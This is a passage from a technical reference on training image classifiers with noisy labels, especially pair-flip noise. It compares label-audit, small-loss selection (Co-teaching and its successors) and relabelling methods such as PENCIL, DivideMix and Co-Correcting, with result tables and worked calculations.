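The fit in step 4 is a margin. With $q(y)$ for the image's allocation under label y, $\mu_k$ for the profile of label k, and the cosine as the measure of similarity, it is

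$$m(y)=\cos\big(q(y),\mu_y\big)-\max_{k\neq y}\cos\big(q(y),\mu_k\big)$$

The audit flags the image when m(a) is greater than m(y), where a is the label from step 3. When the audit compares an image with the profile of that image's own label, it leaves the image out of the average.

Dividing by the sum lets the audit work even after the network has memorised wrong labels. With cross-entropy, the gradient for label y contains the factor $1-u_y$, where $u_y$ is the probability the network gives that label. As the network fits a wrong label, this factor falls towards zero, and the loss and gradient size become as small as those of a right label. The factor multiplies every entry of the gradient equally, so it cancels in the division. The result depends on the image's content and label. A cat labelled "dog" has the internal features of a cat but the error pattern of the label "dog", so it matches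 neither profile well. When the audit swaps the label to "cat", both the features and the error pattern match the "cat" profile.

Li and colleagues tested the audit after moving 40% of the labels in each affected class to a partner class. They used similar-class flips on CIFAR-10 and the superclass cycle on CIFAR-100. The network was a pretrained ViT-S that had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. To get held-out probabilities for confident learning, they trained four more networks for ten epochs each. The first three numeric columns are averages over five runs, and the last two are calculated from them.

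| Dataset and method | Labels flagged | Flag precision | Flag recall | Right labels lost | Noise left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (20.1% wrong), audit | 17.9% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, confident learning | 17.4% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 5% | 8% |
| CIFAR-100 (39.9% wrong), audit | 26.7% | 0.95 | 0.64 | 2% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100, confident learning | 47.4% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 35% | 25% |

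On CIFAR-100, confident learning flagged 47.4% of the labels, with a flag precision of 0.56 and a flag recall of 0.67. These results are close to the values for full memorisation, which are 48%, 0.5 and 0.6, so the held-out networks had probably memorised a good deal after only ten epochs. Shorter training might therefore improve confident learning, although networks trained too briefly also misclassify more of the correctly labelled images.

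The audit has both a better cut-off and a better ranking. Its AUC was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.92 and 0.69 for confident learning and 0.81 and 0.59 for the fitted network's loss. After the audit removes the labels it flags from CIFAR-100, about a fifth of the remaining labels are still wrong, half the original rate.

Wrong labels that name a similar class are the hardest for the audit to find. On iNaturalist with 40% of the labels wrong, the audit found 97% of the wrong labels when they named random species, but only 49% when the wrong labels for each species all named one other species in the same broad group. The two cases differ both in how similar the confused classes are and in how concentrated the errors are. Concentration alone could make wrong labels harder to find, because under a pair flip, 40% of the images used to build the profile for "frog" might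 be dogs, and a dog mislabelled "frog" would then resemble that profile. Testing a full cycle of pair flips between unlike classes would separate the two causes.

Flagging wrong labels more precisely doesn't always give a better network after retraining. Li and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained in 11 settings with human, web or symmetric noise. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 90.2% with the audit and 90.3% with confident learning. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, confident learning was clearly better, at 78.9% against 75.7%. Only 84% of the images it removed had wrong labels, compared with 96% for the audit, but it removed 34% of the training set instead of 21% and so caught many more of the wrong labels.

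## Training only on small-loss examples

The filters described so far are applied before a new network is trained, whereas small-loss selection filters labels during training. In every batch, the network updates only on the images whose labels currently have the lowest loss. An image skipped in one epoch can be used in the next, so an early mistake about a label isn't final.

### Why a low loss suggests a correct label

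Below 50% pair-flip noise, a network that has memorised nothing gives the right label a lower loss than the wrong one, because the right label is more common. The table compares the two losses on clear images at several noise rates, with ten classes.

| Noise | Right label | Wrong label | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% full cycle | 0.22 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| 40% full cycle | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
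| 45% full cycle | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 50% symmetric | 0.69 | 2.89 | 2.20 |

Correct labels have the lower loss in every row of the table, but a real network's losses also vary from image to image. This example assumes that they vary around the table's values with a standard deviation of 0.2, an invented figure. At 45% pair flip, if the network keeps the 55% of images with the lowest loss, about 72% of the selected labels are correct, compared with 55% for a random choice. At 50% symmetric noise, if it keeps the half with the lowest loss, almost 100% are correct.

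A label precision of 72% sounds poor, but the selection also changes what the network learns next. If 72% of the selected dogs carry the label "dog", the network moves towards a probability of 0.72 for "dog" and 0.28 for "frog". The two losses become 0.33 and 1.28, and the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.95. With the same spread, nearly all the labels in the next selection are right. (This calculation is also not from a paper.)

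The same feedback can also reinforce wrong labels. If most of the selected dogs are labelled "frog", the network learns to call dogs frogs, and the next selection is even more likely to include dogs with that label. At 45% pair flip, the correct label's starting advantage is so small that the network could learn either label for a class, which makes the early selections unusually important.

### Co-teaching, step by step

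Co-teaching, the method for which Han and colleagues introduced full-cycle pair flip, trains two networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Call them A and B. For every batch of 128 images:

1. A and B each compute the loss of every label in the batch.
2. Each network picks the share R of the batch with its lowest losses.
3. A updates its weights using the images that B picked, and B updates using the images that A picked.

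The share R depends on the epoch T:

$$R(T)=1-\tau\cdot\min\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\,1\right)$$

Here τ is the final drop rate, which Han and colleagues set to the true noise rate, and $T_k$ is the number of epochs the drop rate takes to reach τ, usually 10. At 45% noise, each network keeps about 99 of the 128 images in epoch 5 and about 70 from epoch 10 onwards.

Training starts with nearly all the data because wrong labels do little harm until the networks begin to memorise them individually. The drop rate has to rise by then, since an example with a memorised wrong label has a low loss and would be kept for training.

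How quickly the drop rate rose made little difference in most of Han and colleagues' tests on MNIST at 45% pair flip. Accuracy was about 88% whether the rate reached its final value after three epochs, ten or a hundred. They call the results stable, but one of their nine schedules, which took 25 epochs, scored only 75.6%. That result is odd because both faster and slower schedules did well, and they don't explain it.

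### Where the errors go

MentorNet, an earlier method, shows why Co-teaching exchanges selections between two networks. Its self-paced version, which needs no clean labels, uses a single network to select small-loss examples. If the network selects an example with a wrong label, training on that example lowers its loss. The example is then more likely to be selected in the next epoch, so mistakes accumulate.

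Decoupling trains two networks and updates them only on images for which their predictions differ, regardless of whether each label is likely to be correct. Han and colleagues found that the labels it used on MNIST were no cleaner than those used in ordinary training.

In Co-teaching, a wrong label that network A selects goes to network B. Training on it lowers its loss in B but doesn't directly make A more likely to select it again. Because B started from different weights, it may give the label a high loss and not send it back. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with 45% of each class flipped to the adjacent one. The updates caused by wrong labels were smaller and accumulated more slowly when the networks exchanged examples than with self-paced selection.

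Exchanging selections only helps with errors that the two networks don't share. For the blurred deer from the discussion of the 50% limit, an ideal learner at 40% noise has a loss of 0.87 on the label "deer" and 0.78 on "dog". Two networks that have learned the noisy probabilities well will both have a lower loss on "dog", so swapping their selections can't correct the error.

### Results at 45% pair flip

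The next table gives Han and colleagues' 2018 results for their nine-layer network, averaged over the last ten epochs.

| Method | MNIST, 45% full cycle | CIFAR-10, 45% full cycle | CIFAR-100, 45% full cycle | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 56.5% | 49.5% | 32.0% | 25.2% |
| Decoupling | 58.0% | 48.8% | 26.1% | 25.8% |
| MentorNet | 80.9% | 58.1% | 31.6% | 39.0% |
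| Co-teaching | 87.6% | 72.6% | 34.8% | 41.4% |

Exchanging the selections matters most under pair flip. On CIFAR-10, Co-teaching beat MentorNet by 14.5 points at 45% pair flip but by only 2.9 points at 50% symmetric noise. On MNIST, the differences were 6.8 and 1.3 points. The feedback argument predicts this, because training on its own selections harms a network much more when right and wrong labels have similar losses. MentorNet's MNIST scores also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points against 0.2 for Co-teaching.

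With 100 classes, Co-teaching gained only 2.8 points over ordinary training under pair flip, compared with 16.2 points under symmetric noise. A likely reason is that a difficult image with a correct label can have a higher loss than an easy image with a wrong one. Suppose the network gives the true class and its partner a combined probability m. At 45% pair flip, a correct label then has a loss of −ln(0.55m) and a wrong one −ln(0.45m). An easy image with m = 0.9 has a loss of 0.90 when its label is wrong, while a harder image with m = 0.6 has a loss of 1.11 when its label is correct, so small-loss selection picks the mislabeled image first.

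This happens whenever m for the harder image is less than 82% of m for the easier one, since 0.45/0.55 is 0.82. On CIFAR-100, where even clean training leaves many images uncertain, differences of that size must be common. At 50% symmetric noise over 100 classes, each wrong label is 99 times rarer than the right one, and ordinary differences in difficulty seldom outweigh that. (The explanation and the figures are calculations for this reference. Han and colleagues say only that accuracy is lower on CIFAR-100 because it has more classes.)

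### How much to drop

Han and colleagues assumed that the noise rate was known. They also varied the final drop rate on MNIST as a multiple of the true noise rate:

| Drop rate ÷ noise rate | 45% full cycle | 50% symmetric | 20% symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 75.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.75 | 77.9% | 82.0% | 96.3% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 91.3% | 97.3% |
| 1.25 | 97.9% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| 1.5 | 69.5% | 79.4% | 99.4% |

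Dropping too few examples leaves wrong labels in the selection even if the ranking is perfect. If the drop rate is set to half the true noise rate of 45%, the networks drop 22.5% of each batch, and at least 29% of the labels they keep are wrong. At three quarters of the true rate, at least 17% are wrong.

Even the exact rate is slightly too low, because the number of wrong labels varies between batches. In a batch of 128, it averages 57.6, with a standard deviation of 5.6. Some batches therefore have fewer correct labels than the quota of 70, and the networks fill the rest with wrong ones. Even with a perfect ranking, about 3% of the selected labels would be wrong (calculated here). At 1.25 times the true rate, the quota falls to 56 images, and nearly every batch has enough correct labels to fill it. This, together with the smaller number of doubtful labels near the cut-off, could account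 for much of the rise from 87.6% to 97.9%.

The drop to 69.5% at 1.5 times the rate is harder to explain. Han and colleagues suggest that the networks no longer get enough training data, but 19,500 images, about a third of MNIST, should be enough for a network to score far higher than 69.5%. The score is close to what a network would get if it recognised seven digits almost perfectly and never predicted the other three. Likewise, the 79.4% under symmetric noise would fit a network that never predicted two of the digits.

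Small-loss selection could produce this result because it ranks all the images in a batch together. At 45% noise, each digit's correctly labeled images make up about 5.5% of the data, so six digits are enough to fill a quota of 32.5%. Once the networks classify those six with almost no loss, the method may never select images of the other digits. This explanation is an inference, and it requires the same digits to be excluded in every run, since the runs differed by only 0.02 points. Measuring recall for each digit would show whether this happened.

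Someone choosing the drop rate doesn't have this table. Han and colleagues say that the noise rate can be estimated from a validation set, but pair flips make it easy to underestimate. For example, if a network has fully memorised labels with 45% full-cycle pair flips, INCV's formula for symmetric noise would estimate the noise rate at about 30%, two thirds of the true rate. On MNIST, setting the drop rate to three quarters of the true noise rate already lowered accuracy by ten points.

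### Disagreement or agreement between the networks

The two networks in Co-teaching become more alike as training continues. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) found that the difference between the networks' output probabilities on MNIST shrank steadily. Once the networks agree on everything, exchanging selections has no effect and Co-teaching becomes MentorNet. Yu, Han and colleagues' method, Co-teaching+, first keeps only the images on which the two predictions differ, as in Decoupling. The networks then pick small-loss examples from that group and exchange them. This kept the two networks different throughout training.

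The disadvantage is that few images remain. If each network misclassifies a tenth of the images as the partner class, independently of the other, they disagree on 18% of a batch, or 23 images out of 128. At a drop rate of 45%, each network would then train on about 13. Under a pair flip, these are also images for which the networks waver between the true class and its partner, so their losses say the least about which label is right. (Both points are inferences.)

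Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, took the opposite approach. Their method, JoCoR, pulls the two networks together. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the networks' class probabilities on an image, its loss is

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,(L_1+L_2)+\lambda\,\big(D(p_1\Vert p_2)+D(p_2\Vert p_1)\big)$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two cross-entropy losses, D measures how far one set of probabilities is from the other, and λ sets the balance. Both networks train on the images for which this joint loss is lowest. The argument is that two different networks are unlikely to agree on a wrong label.

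That argument is weaker for pair flips. If both networks have learned to give every clear image of a dog a probability of 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "frog", their predictions on these images match exactly. The agreement term is then zero whether the label is right or wrong, and only the cross-entropy terms distinguish the two cases.

JoCoR's main tests didn't include heavy pair-flip noise across all classes. The "asymmetry 40%" setting used by Wei, Feng and colleagues changes labels in only half the classes, so 20% of all labels are wrong. On MNIST with this noise, JoCoR scored 95.2%, Co-teaching+ 93.3%, Co-teaching 90.3% and ordinary training 79.0%. JoCoR therefore works on mild flips between similar classes, but these scores can't be compared with Co-teaching's 87.6% under 45% pair-flip noise.

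### Using the skipped examples

Co-teaching ignores the high-loss images. *Pumpout* (Han, Niu and colleagues, 2018) uses them to undo memorisation. It updates the network as usual on small-loss images but reverses the update on the rest, which lowers the probability the network assigns to their labels. A factor γ between 0 and 1 makes the reversed steps smaller. The same group developed the idea further in SIGUA (2020).

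In *Pumpout*'s experiments at 45% pair flip, adding the reversed updates to MentorNet raised test accuracy and label precision on MNIST. Accuracy still declined during training, but more slowly. Under symmetric noise, the decline almost stopped. The loss gap may explain the difference. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.2, about a third of the skipped labels at 45% pair flip are correct (calculated here), so about a third of the reversed updates would push the network away from correct labels.

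Shi, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-paced Resistance Learning against Overfitting on Noisy Labels*, proposed a single-network method that doesn't need the noise rate. It has two stages:

1. The network trains normally on all the data until its accuracy on held-out noisy labels peaks.
2. It continues with a set of small-loss images drawn from the whole dataset. The set grows step by step until it includes every image, while a second loss, the resistance loss, gets a larger and larger weight.

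When the noise rate is unknown, the size of the starting set is the largest number of training labels that had a probability of at least 0.5 at any one time during the first stage, but no less than 10% and no more than 50% of the dataset. The 0.5 threshold suits a pair flip for the same reason as the threshold in truncated generalised cross-entropy.

The resistance loss compares the network's current probabilities for an image, $p_j^{(t)}$, with those from the epoch before:

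$$L_{\text{res}}=-\sum_{j}p_j^{(t-1)}\ln p_j^{(t)}$$

This loss doesn't involve the label. It slows changes in the predictions and tends to flatten them. Shi and colleagues trained a network normally for 100 epochs and then on this loss alone for another 200, during which its predictions drifted towards equal probabilities for all ten classes.

Slowing changes in the network's predictions is a sensible response to a heavy pair flip. Before memorisation starts, the network already ranks the true class first for most clear images. If its predictions then stay roughly the same, it doesn't have to identify the wrong labels, which a gap of 0.20 makes very difficult.

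Shi and colleagues reran the older methods at 45% full-cycle noise, using a ResNet-18 and a 13-layer convolutional network. They gave the true noise rate to Co-teaching and Co-teaching+ but not to self-paced resistance learning. The scores are averages over the last ten epochs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 13 layers | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, 13 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
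| Ordinary training | 51.5% | 50.7% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| Decoupling | 50.2% | 50.6% | 36.7% | 37.3% |
| MentorNet | 49.9% | 53.0% | 33.9% | 31.9% |
| Co-teaching | 79.1% | 80.2% | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Co-teaching+ | 60.1% | 77.5% | 35.0% | 43.2% |
| Self-paced resistance | 91.9% | 83.7% | 53.6% | 47.3% |

Co-teaching again shows a large gain on CIFAR-10 and a small one on CIFAR-100, as it did in 2018. Its CIFAR-10 scores are higher than the original 72.6%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to randomly shifting and mirroring the training images. Co-teaching+ is unreliable. It beats Co-teaching by almost six points on CIFAR-100 with the 13-layer network but trails it by 19 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

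The 91.9% for self-paced resistance learning is only 2.3 points below the same network's best accuracy with clean labels, 94.2%. So at least on CIFAR-10, a 45% full cycle need not lower accuracy much. However, the method has settings to tune. On CIFAR-100, the best weight for the resistance loss was higher for pair flips than for symmetric noise, and too large a weight lowered accuracy. Shi and colleagues suggest choosing the weight by cross-validation on noisy labels, but this is less reliable close to the 50% limit.

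### Doing without the second network or the noise rate

Training two networks takes roughly twice the computation. *Jump-teaching* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one network, with its earlier state in place of the second. The network's selection of images in one epoch determines which images it trains on in the next. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, the selections of one network in different epochs overlapped less than those of two networks trained side by side. An earlier version of the same network can therefore provide more of the disagreement that Co-teaching relies on than a second network can.

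Jump-teaching also replaces the ranking within a batch, so it needs no drop rate. It gives each class a binary code, and any two codes differ in half their digits. An extra output predicts the code, and each digit has its own loss. The method treats a label as clean if the variance of these digit losses is at most 0.001, because a wrong label should fit some digits well and others badly. It also treats a label as clean if it matches the main classifier's prediction.

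For a pair flip, selection probably depends mostly on the match with the prediction at first. Suppose the extra output has learned the noisy probabilities at 45% noise. The digits that "dog" and "frog" share have no loss, and the others have a loss of 0.60 if the label is right and 0.80 if it is wrong. The variances are 0.09 and 0.16, so both labels fail the test by a wide margin (calculated here). However, the main classifier predicts "dog" for clear dogs as long as it hasn't memorised the wrong labels, so the right labels match its prediction and the wrong ones don't.

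Ji and colleagues' main comparison uses asymmetric noise at a nominal rate of 40%. On CIFAR-10, where they flip labels between similar classes, Jump-teaching scored 90.7%, self-paced resistance learning 89.8%, Co-teaching 79.2% and ordinary training 75.9%. On CIFAR-100, the scores in the same order were 68.4%, 58.7%, 40.0% and 40.1%. Ordinary training's 40.1% suggests that the flips affected every CIFAR-100 class. If so, two fifths of all labels were wrong, and Co-teaching did no better than ordinary training at that noise level. The comparison does not include 45% noise, where the loss gap is half as large as at 40%.

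Jump-teaching processed 4,070 images per second with peak memory use of 0.70 GB, almost the same as ordinary training (4,160 images per second and 0.68 GB). Co-teaching processed 1,810 images per second and needed 1.53 GB.

*CA2C* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps two networks but no longer uses the noise rate. It gives the networks different tasks to stop them from becoming alike. After a warm-up on the original labels, one network learns which few classes an image might belong to, and the other learns which classes it doesn't belong to. Each network's predictions supply the training targets for the other. A running count of how often each class has been a candidate then determines which one the first network should favour.

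Two candidates worked best in their tests. That number seems ideal for a pair flip because the list would include both the true class and its partner, but if both are listed in every epoch, their counts are equal and can't be used to tell them apart. It is therefore an open question how well the method copes with a heavy full cycle.

On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels flipped to similar classes, CA2C reached 65.6% with a seven-layer network. Ordinary training scored 27.3%, Co-teaching 28.4%, JoCoR 32.7% and Co-teaching+ 33.6%. Sheng and colleagues took most of the competing scores from earlier papers, so small differences are unreliable, but CA2C's lead of more than 30 points is too large to dismiss. The older methods can lower accuracy on real data. On Food-101N, a set of web food images with about 20% of labels wrong, Co-teaching scored 61.9%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training.

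### A drop rate for each class

Ranking all the images in a batch together by loss favours easy classes. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) found that existing selection methods, including small-loss selection and a criterion based on how much an image's predictions fluctuate, select class-imbalanced sets of images whatever the dataset or noise type. *Improving Medical Annotation Quality to Decrease Labeling Burden Using Stratified Noisy Cross-Validation* (2020) describes the same problem for Co-teaching when classes differ in size, because common classes tend to have low losses early in training.

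Under a full cycle, every label has the same share of errors, so one drop rate is at least right on average. Under a similar-class flip, it is wrong for every label. At a nominal 40% on CIFAR-10, with cat and dog exchanging labels, the shares are as follows (calculated from the class counts):

| Label | Share of wrong labels |
| --- | --- |
| Truck, bird, deer, frog, ship | 0% |
| Automobile, airplane, horse | 29% |
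| Cat, dog | 40% |

Dropping 20% of each class discards good images of trucks and birds while keeping many mislabelled images of cats and dogs. Losing the good images is especially harmful because label flips have already moved 40% of the truck and bird images into other classes.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, faced an extreme case of this in astronomy when separating real transient events, such as supernovae, from false detections. Their "transient" class consisted of artificial events they had inserted into telescope images, so its labels were reliable. Their "bogus" class consisted of everything the survey had detected, including some real transients, so labels were flipped only from transient to bogus. To test heavier noise, they moved artificial events into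 the bogus class until these made up about 15%, 25% or 35% of it.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues' version of Co-teaching ranks the images of each class separately and drops a different share from each. The two networks still exchange their selections. This version can concentrate its removals on the class that contains the errors, whereas ordinary Co-teaching might discard rare but informative transients because they have a high loss. They report that it remained stable under severe contamination. However, the user must supply two noise rates instead of one.

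Ranking images separately for each label is difficult with many classes. A batch of 128 images from CIFAR-100 contains one or two images per label, which is too few to drop 45% of them. The method would need much larger batches or a ranking over the whole dataset. Self-paced resistance learning already ranks the whole dataset once per epoch, and splitting that ranking by label would put about 500 images in each.

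## Replacing the wrong labels

Filtering out mislabelled images discards pictures that would be useful with the right labels. At 45% pair flip, even a perfect filter would leave CIFAR-100 with only 275 images per class. Relabelling keeps every image and gives the suspect ones a new label, usually the network's own prediction. But the network learned from the same noisy labels, so the new label may repeat the mistake.

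### Bootstrapping

The simplest version is bootstrapping, from the 2014 paper whose digit experiments anticipated pair flip. It trains the network on a mixture of the given label and the current prediction. If y is the given label, written as 1 for that class and 0 for all others, and p is the network's list of class probabilities, the target is

$$t=\beta y+(1-\beta)p$$

with the same weight β for every image.

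This changes less than it seems to. Cross-entropy moves the class scores in proportion to p − t. If the target stays fixed during the update, that difference equals β(p − y), which is the ordinary update multiplied by β. The network then memorises the same wrong labels, only more slowly. (This is a derivation for this reference. The original method lets the target vary during the update, which adds a reward for confident predictions.)

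A second version mixes in only the predicted class, not the full list of probabilities. Han and colleagues used it in their 2018 comparison because it performed better. Suppose β is 0.8 and the network correctly predicts "dog" for a dog labelled "frog". The target is then 0.8 for "frog" and 0.2 for "dog", so training still pushes the network towards "frog". Once the network predicts "frog", the target is entirely "frog" and the prediction no longer offsets the wrong label.

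At 45% full-cycle noise, bootstrapping scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10, against 49.5% for ordinary training. The gap is about the size of the variation between runs. On MNIST the scores were 57.2% and 56.5%, and on CIFAR-100 they were 32.1% and 32.0%.

### Joint optimisation and PENCIL

Joint optimisation, which Tanaka and colleagues introduced in 2018, drops the given label from the target. It alternates between two steps:

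1. Keep the labels fixed and train the network on them.
2. Keep the network fixed and replace each label with the current prediction, t ← p.

The replacement label can be the network's full list of predicted probabilities or only its top class. Relabelling has to begin before the network memorises the wrong labels, because after that its predictions reproduce them.

PENCIL, which Yi and Wu published in 2019, changes the labels gradually. Liu, Li and Sun (2021), in *Co-Correcting*, build on its update rule. Each image has a stored list of scores s, which starts at 10 for the given label and 0 for the other classes. The softmax of s is the current label t, and gradient descent adjusts s along with the network:

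$$s\leftarrow s-\lambda\frac{\partial L}{\partial s},\qquad L=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{t_k}-\alpha\sum_k y_k\ln t_k+\text{entropy term}$$

The first term of the loss moves the label towards the network's prediction, and the second, weighted by α, keeps it close to the original label. The entropy term pushes the network to concentrate its prediction on one class instead of spreading probability evenly across classes. The step size λ is in the thousands for MNIST.

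Setting the derivative to zero shows where the label settles if the prediction stays the same (another derivation made here):

$$t=\frac{p+\alpha y}{1+\alpha}$$

PENCIL uses the same mixture as bootstrapping but stores the result, so the network trains on the corrected label from then on. For a dog's label to change from "frog" to "dog", the network's probability for "dog" must exceed its probability for "frog" by more than α. If the network has learned the label frequencies and memorised nothing, this gap is 1−2ε under a full cycle, which is 0.6 at 20% noise and 0.1 at 45%. At 50% symmetric noise over ten classes, the gap is 0.44. A value of α that works well at 20% pair flip can therefore block every correction at 45%. Liu and colleagues advise lowering α under extreme noise, which fits this calculation.

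### DivideMix

DivideMix (2020), by Li, Socher and Hoi, combines relabelling with small-loss selection. It trains two networks and fits two overlapping bell curves to the training losses, one for right labels and one for wrong ones. This gives each label a probability w of being right. Labels with a high w stay in the labelled set, and the method treats the other images as unlabelled. The targets are

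$$t=wy+(1-w)p\ \text{ (labelled)},\qquad t=\text{sharpen}\left(\frac{p^{(1)}+p^{(2)}}{2}\right)\ \text{ (unlabelled)}$$

where the second formula averages the two networks' predictions. Sharpening raises each probability to a power and rescales the list, which favours the leading class. DivideMix then blends random pairs of images and their targets in the same proportions and trains on the blends.

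Discarding a suspect label is safer under pair flip than mixing it into the target. Suppose a network has learned the frequencies at 45% noise, and its losses vary around 0.60 and 0.80 with the invented standard deviation of 0.2 from the small-loss example. A typical dog labelled "frog" then has a label weight of w = 0.43. The mixed target would be 0.68 for "frog", so it would still favour the wrong label. If the method instead treats the image as unlabelled and sharpens the predicted probabilities by squaring them, the target is 0.60 for "dog".

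The split itself is poor in this example, however. With a threshold of w = 0.5, about 38% of the wrong labels stay in the labelled set, whereas almost none would at 50% symmetric noise. (All of these figures are calculations for an idealised network.)

### When relabelling reduces the errors

Whether relabelling helps depends on the flags as well as the replacements. Suppose an audit flags labels with flag precision P and flag recall R, and a program gives every flagged image a different label. Of W wrong labels, the audit catches RW, and the program gives a share r of those the true class. The audit also flags RW(1−P)/P right labels, and changing those makes them wrong. The number of wrong labels is therefore multiplied by

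$$1-Rr+\frac{R(1-P)}{P}$$

It falls only if r is greater than (1−P)/P. (This formula and its uses below are derivations for this reference.)

The next table applies it to the two audits that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 on CIFAR-100 with 39.9% wrong labels. The table assumes that every replacement label is correct (r = 1).

| Audit | P | R | r needed to break even | Errors that remain | Wrong labels after relabelling | Wrong labels after removal |
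| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident learning | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 86% | 34% | 25% |
| Label-swap audit | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 39% | 16% | 20% |

When the audit's flags are imprecise, removing the flagged images leaves cleaner labels than relabelling them, even though relabelling gives every flagged mislabelled image its true class. Relabelling leaves cleaner labels when the flags are precise and r is above about 0.85, and it also keeps all the images.

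The simple cross-validation audit does worse. After full memorisation, its flag precision under a full cycle is one half, so the break-even value of r is 1. Relabelling therefore cannot reduce the number of errors, although removing the flagged images would still help.

Under pair flip, wrong labels are easy to replace once flagged, and almost all the difficulty is in flagging them. If a "frog" label is wrong, the image must be a dog, so anyone who knows the pattern can replace every wrong label correctly (r = 1). A network that doesn't know the pattern has probably seen enough dogs labelled "frog" to rank "dog" second. Under symmetric noise, it would have to choose among the nine other classes.

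In Liu and colleagues' medical experiments, relabelling fell on both sides of the break-even point. Both datasets have two classes, so random flips exchange labels equally between the two partner classes. One dataset has about 2,000 training images of hard-to-classify skin lesions, and the other has about 26,000 images of lymph-node tissue. The table gives the share of training labels that were wrong after relabelling by Co-Correcting, the method described below.

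| Wrong labels before | After, skin lesions | After, lymph nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 24.7% | 7.7% |
| 40% | 36.9% | 12.6% |

On the skin images, the method nearly doubled the number of wrong labels at 5% noise. Few labels were wrong to begin with, and many difficult images could be mistaken for mislabeled ones. Test accuracy was still 78.5%, against 63.0% for ordinary training, so the other parts of the method must have helped.

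### When the prediction confirms the wrong label

A network's prediction is most useful for correcting a label when its mistakes are independent of the label's. Under pair flip the mistakes are correlated, because the network's errors concentrate on the same class as the wrong labels. Suppose a network has memorised its training labels and predicts the class of a mislabelled image it hasn't seen. With full-cycle pair flip at 45%, its prediction matches the wrong label 45% of the time. With 50% symmetric noise over ten classes, the two match only about 6% of the time (calculated here).

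*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* measured how often replacement labels were correct on CIFAR-100N, where human labelling errors partly concentrate on similar classes. Even with the paper's own correction method, the proposed replacements for mislabelled images were right only 31% of the time and repeated the wrong label 52% of the time. Among the mislabelled images that looked most likely to be clean, they repeated the wrong label 99.7% of the time.

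Sharpening amplifies whichever class is ahead. If the network's probability for the true class is 0.55 and each round of training brings it to the sharpened target, it goes to 0.60, 0.69, 0.83 and 0.96. That works well for a clear dog. For the blurred deer from the discussion of the 50% limit, however, "dog" is the more probable label at 40% noise. Sharpening favours it, so the program may change a correct "deer" label to "dog". Relabelling then writes the shifted boundary into the training data. (This, too, is a calculation for an idealised network.)

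### Relabelling added to Co-teaching

*A Novel Self-Supervised Re-labeling Approach for Training with Noisy Labels* (Mandal, Bharadwaj and Biswas, 2020) provides the clearest test of what relabelling adds at 45% pair flip. Its method first trains two networks with Co-teaching for 30 epochs. It then picks one of them and averages that network's internal features over the lowest-loss images of each class. Each high-loss image gets the label of the class whose average features are closest to its own, if the match is confident enough. The chosen network then continues training alone on the low-loss images and the relabelled ones.

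They also tested a version that first trains the network to recognise whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This step uses no class labels, so wrong labels can't affect it. The Co-teaching scores are those published by Han and colleagues, and all scores are averages over the last ten epochs.

| Dataset and noise | Co-teaching | With relabelling | With rotation training too |
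| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 45% pair flip | 87.6% | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair flip | 72.6% | 78.1% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair flip | 34.8% | 31.8% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 41.4% | 41.5% | 52.9% |

On CIFAR-100, relabelling alone made the network worse under pair flip, and Mandal and colleagues suspect that many of the new labels were wrong. The main problem was probably that the features separated the 100 classes too poorly to begin with, which would explain why rotation training added about seven points. The class averages are probably not the main problem, because even if 28% of the images behind the "frog" average are dogs, that average still lies much closer to frogs than to dogs.

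Two further tests support selecting early and strictly. Relabelling MNIST after 10 epochs instead of 30 raised accuracy from 94.7% to 97.4%. Setting the drop rate to 50% instead of the true noise rate of 45% raised it to 97.8%, and the same change added about three points on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100.

### Co-Correcting

Co-Correcting also trains two networks, but both have a say in the new labels. It has four stages:

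1. The networks warm up on low-loss images for which their predictions agree.
2. A clustering step sorts the training images into three groups, from typical to unusual.
3. The method updates labels by PENCIL's rule, using the sum of the two networks' gradients. It begins with the most typical images and adds the other groups later.
4. The networks train further on the corrected labels.

If both networks favour the same new label, their gradients add up and the label changes quickly. If they disagree, the gradients partly cancel. On the lymph-node images at 40% noise, 87.4% of the labels were right after correction with two networks, compared with 79.7% with one.

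Liu and colleagues reported these results for MNIST under pair flip in 2021. They describe the flips only as mistakes between very similar classes, but the 56.7% accuracy of ordinary training at 45% noise is consistent with flips in every class.

| Method | 20% | 45% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 92.5% | 56.7% |
| Co-teaching | 93.0% | 56.7% |
| Co-teaching+ | 97.4% | 63.7% |
| PENCIL | 99.5% | 68.4% |
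| DivideMix | 99.0% | 99.1% |
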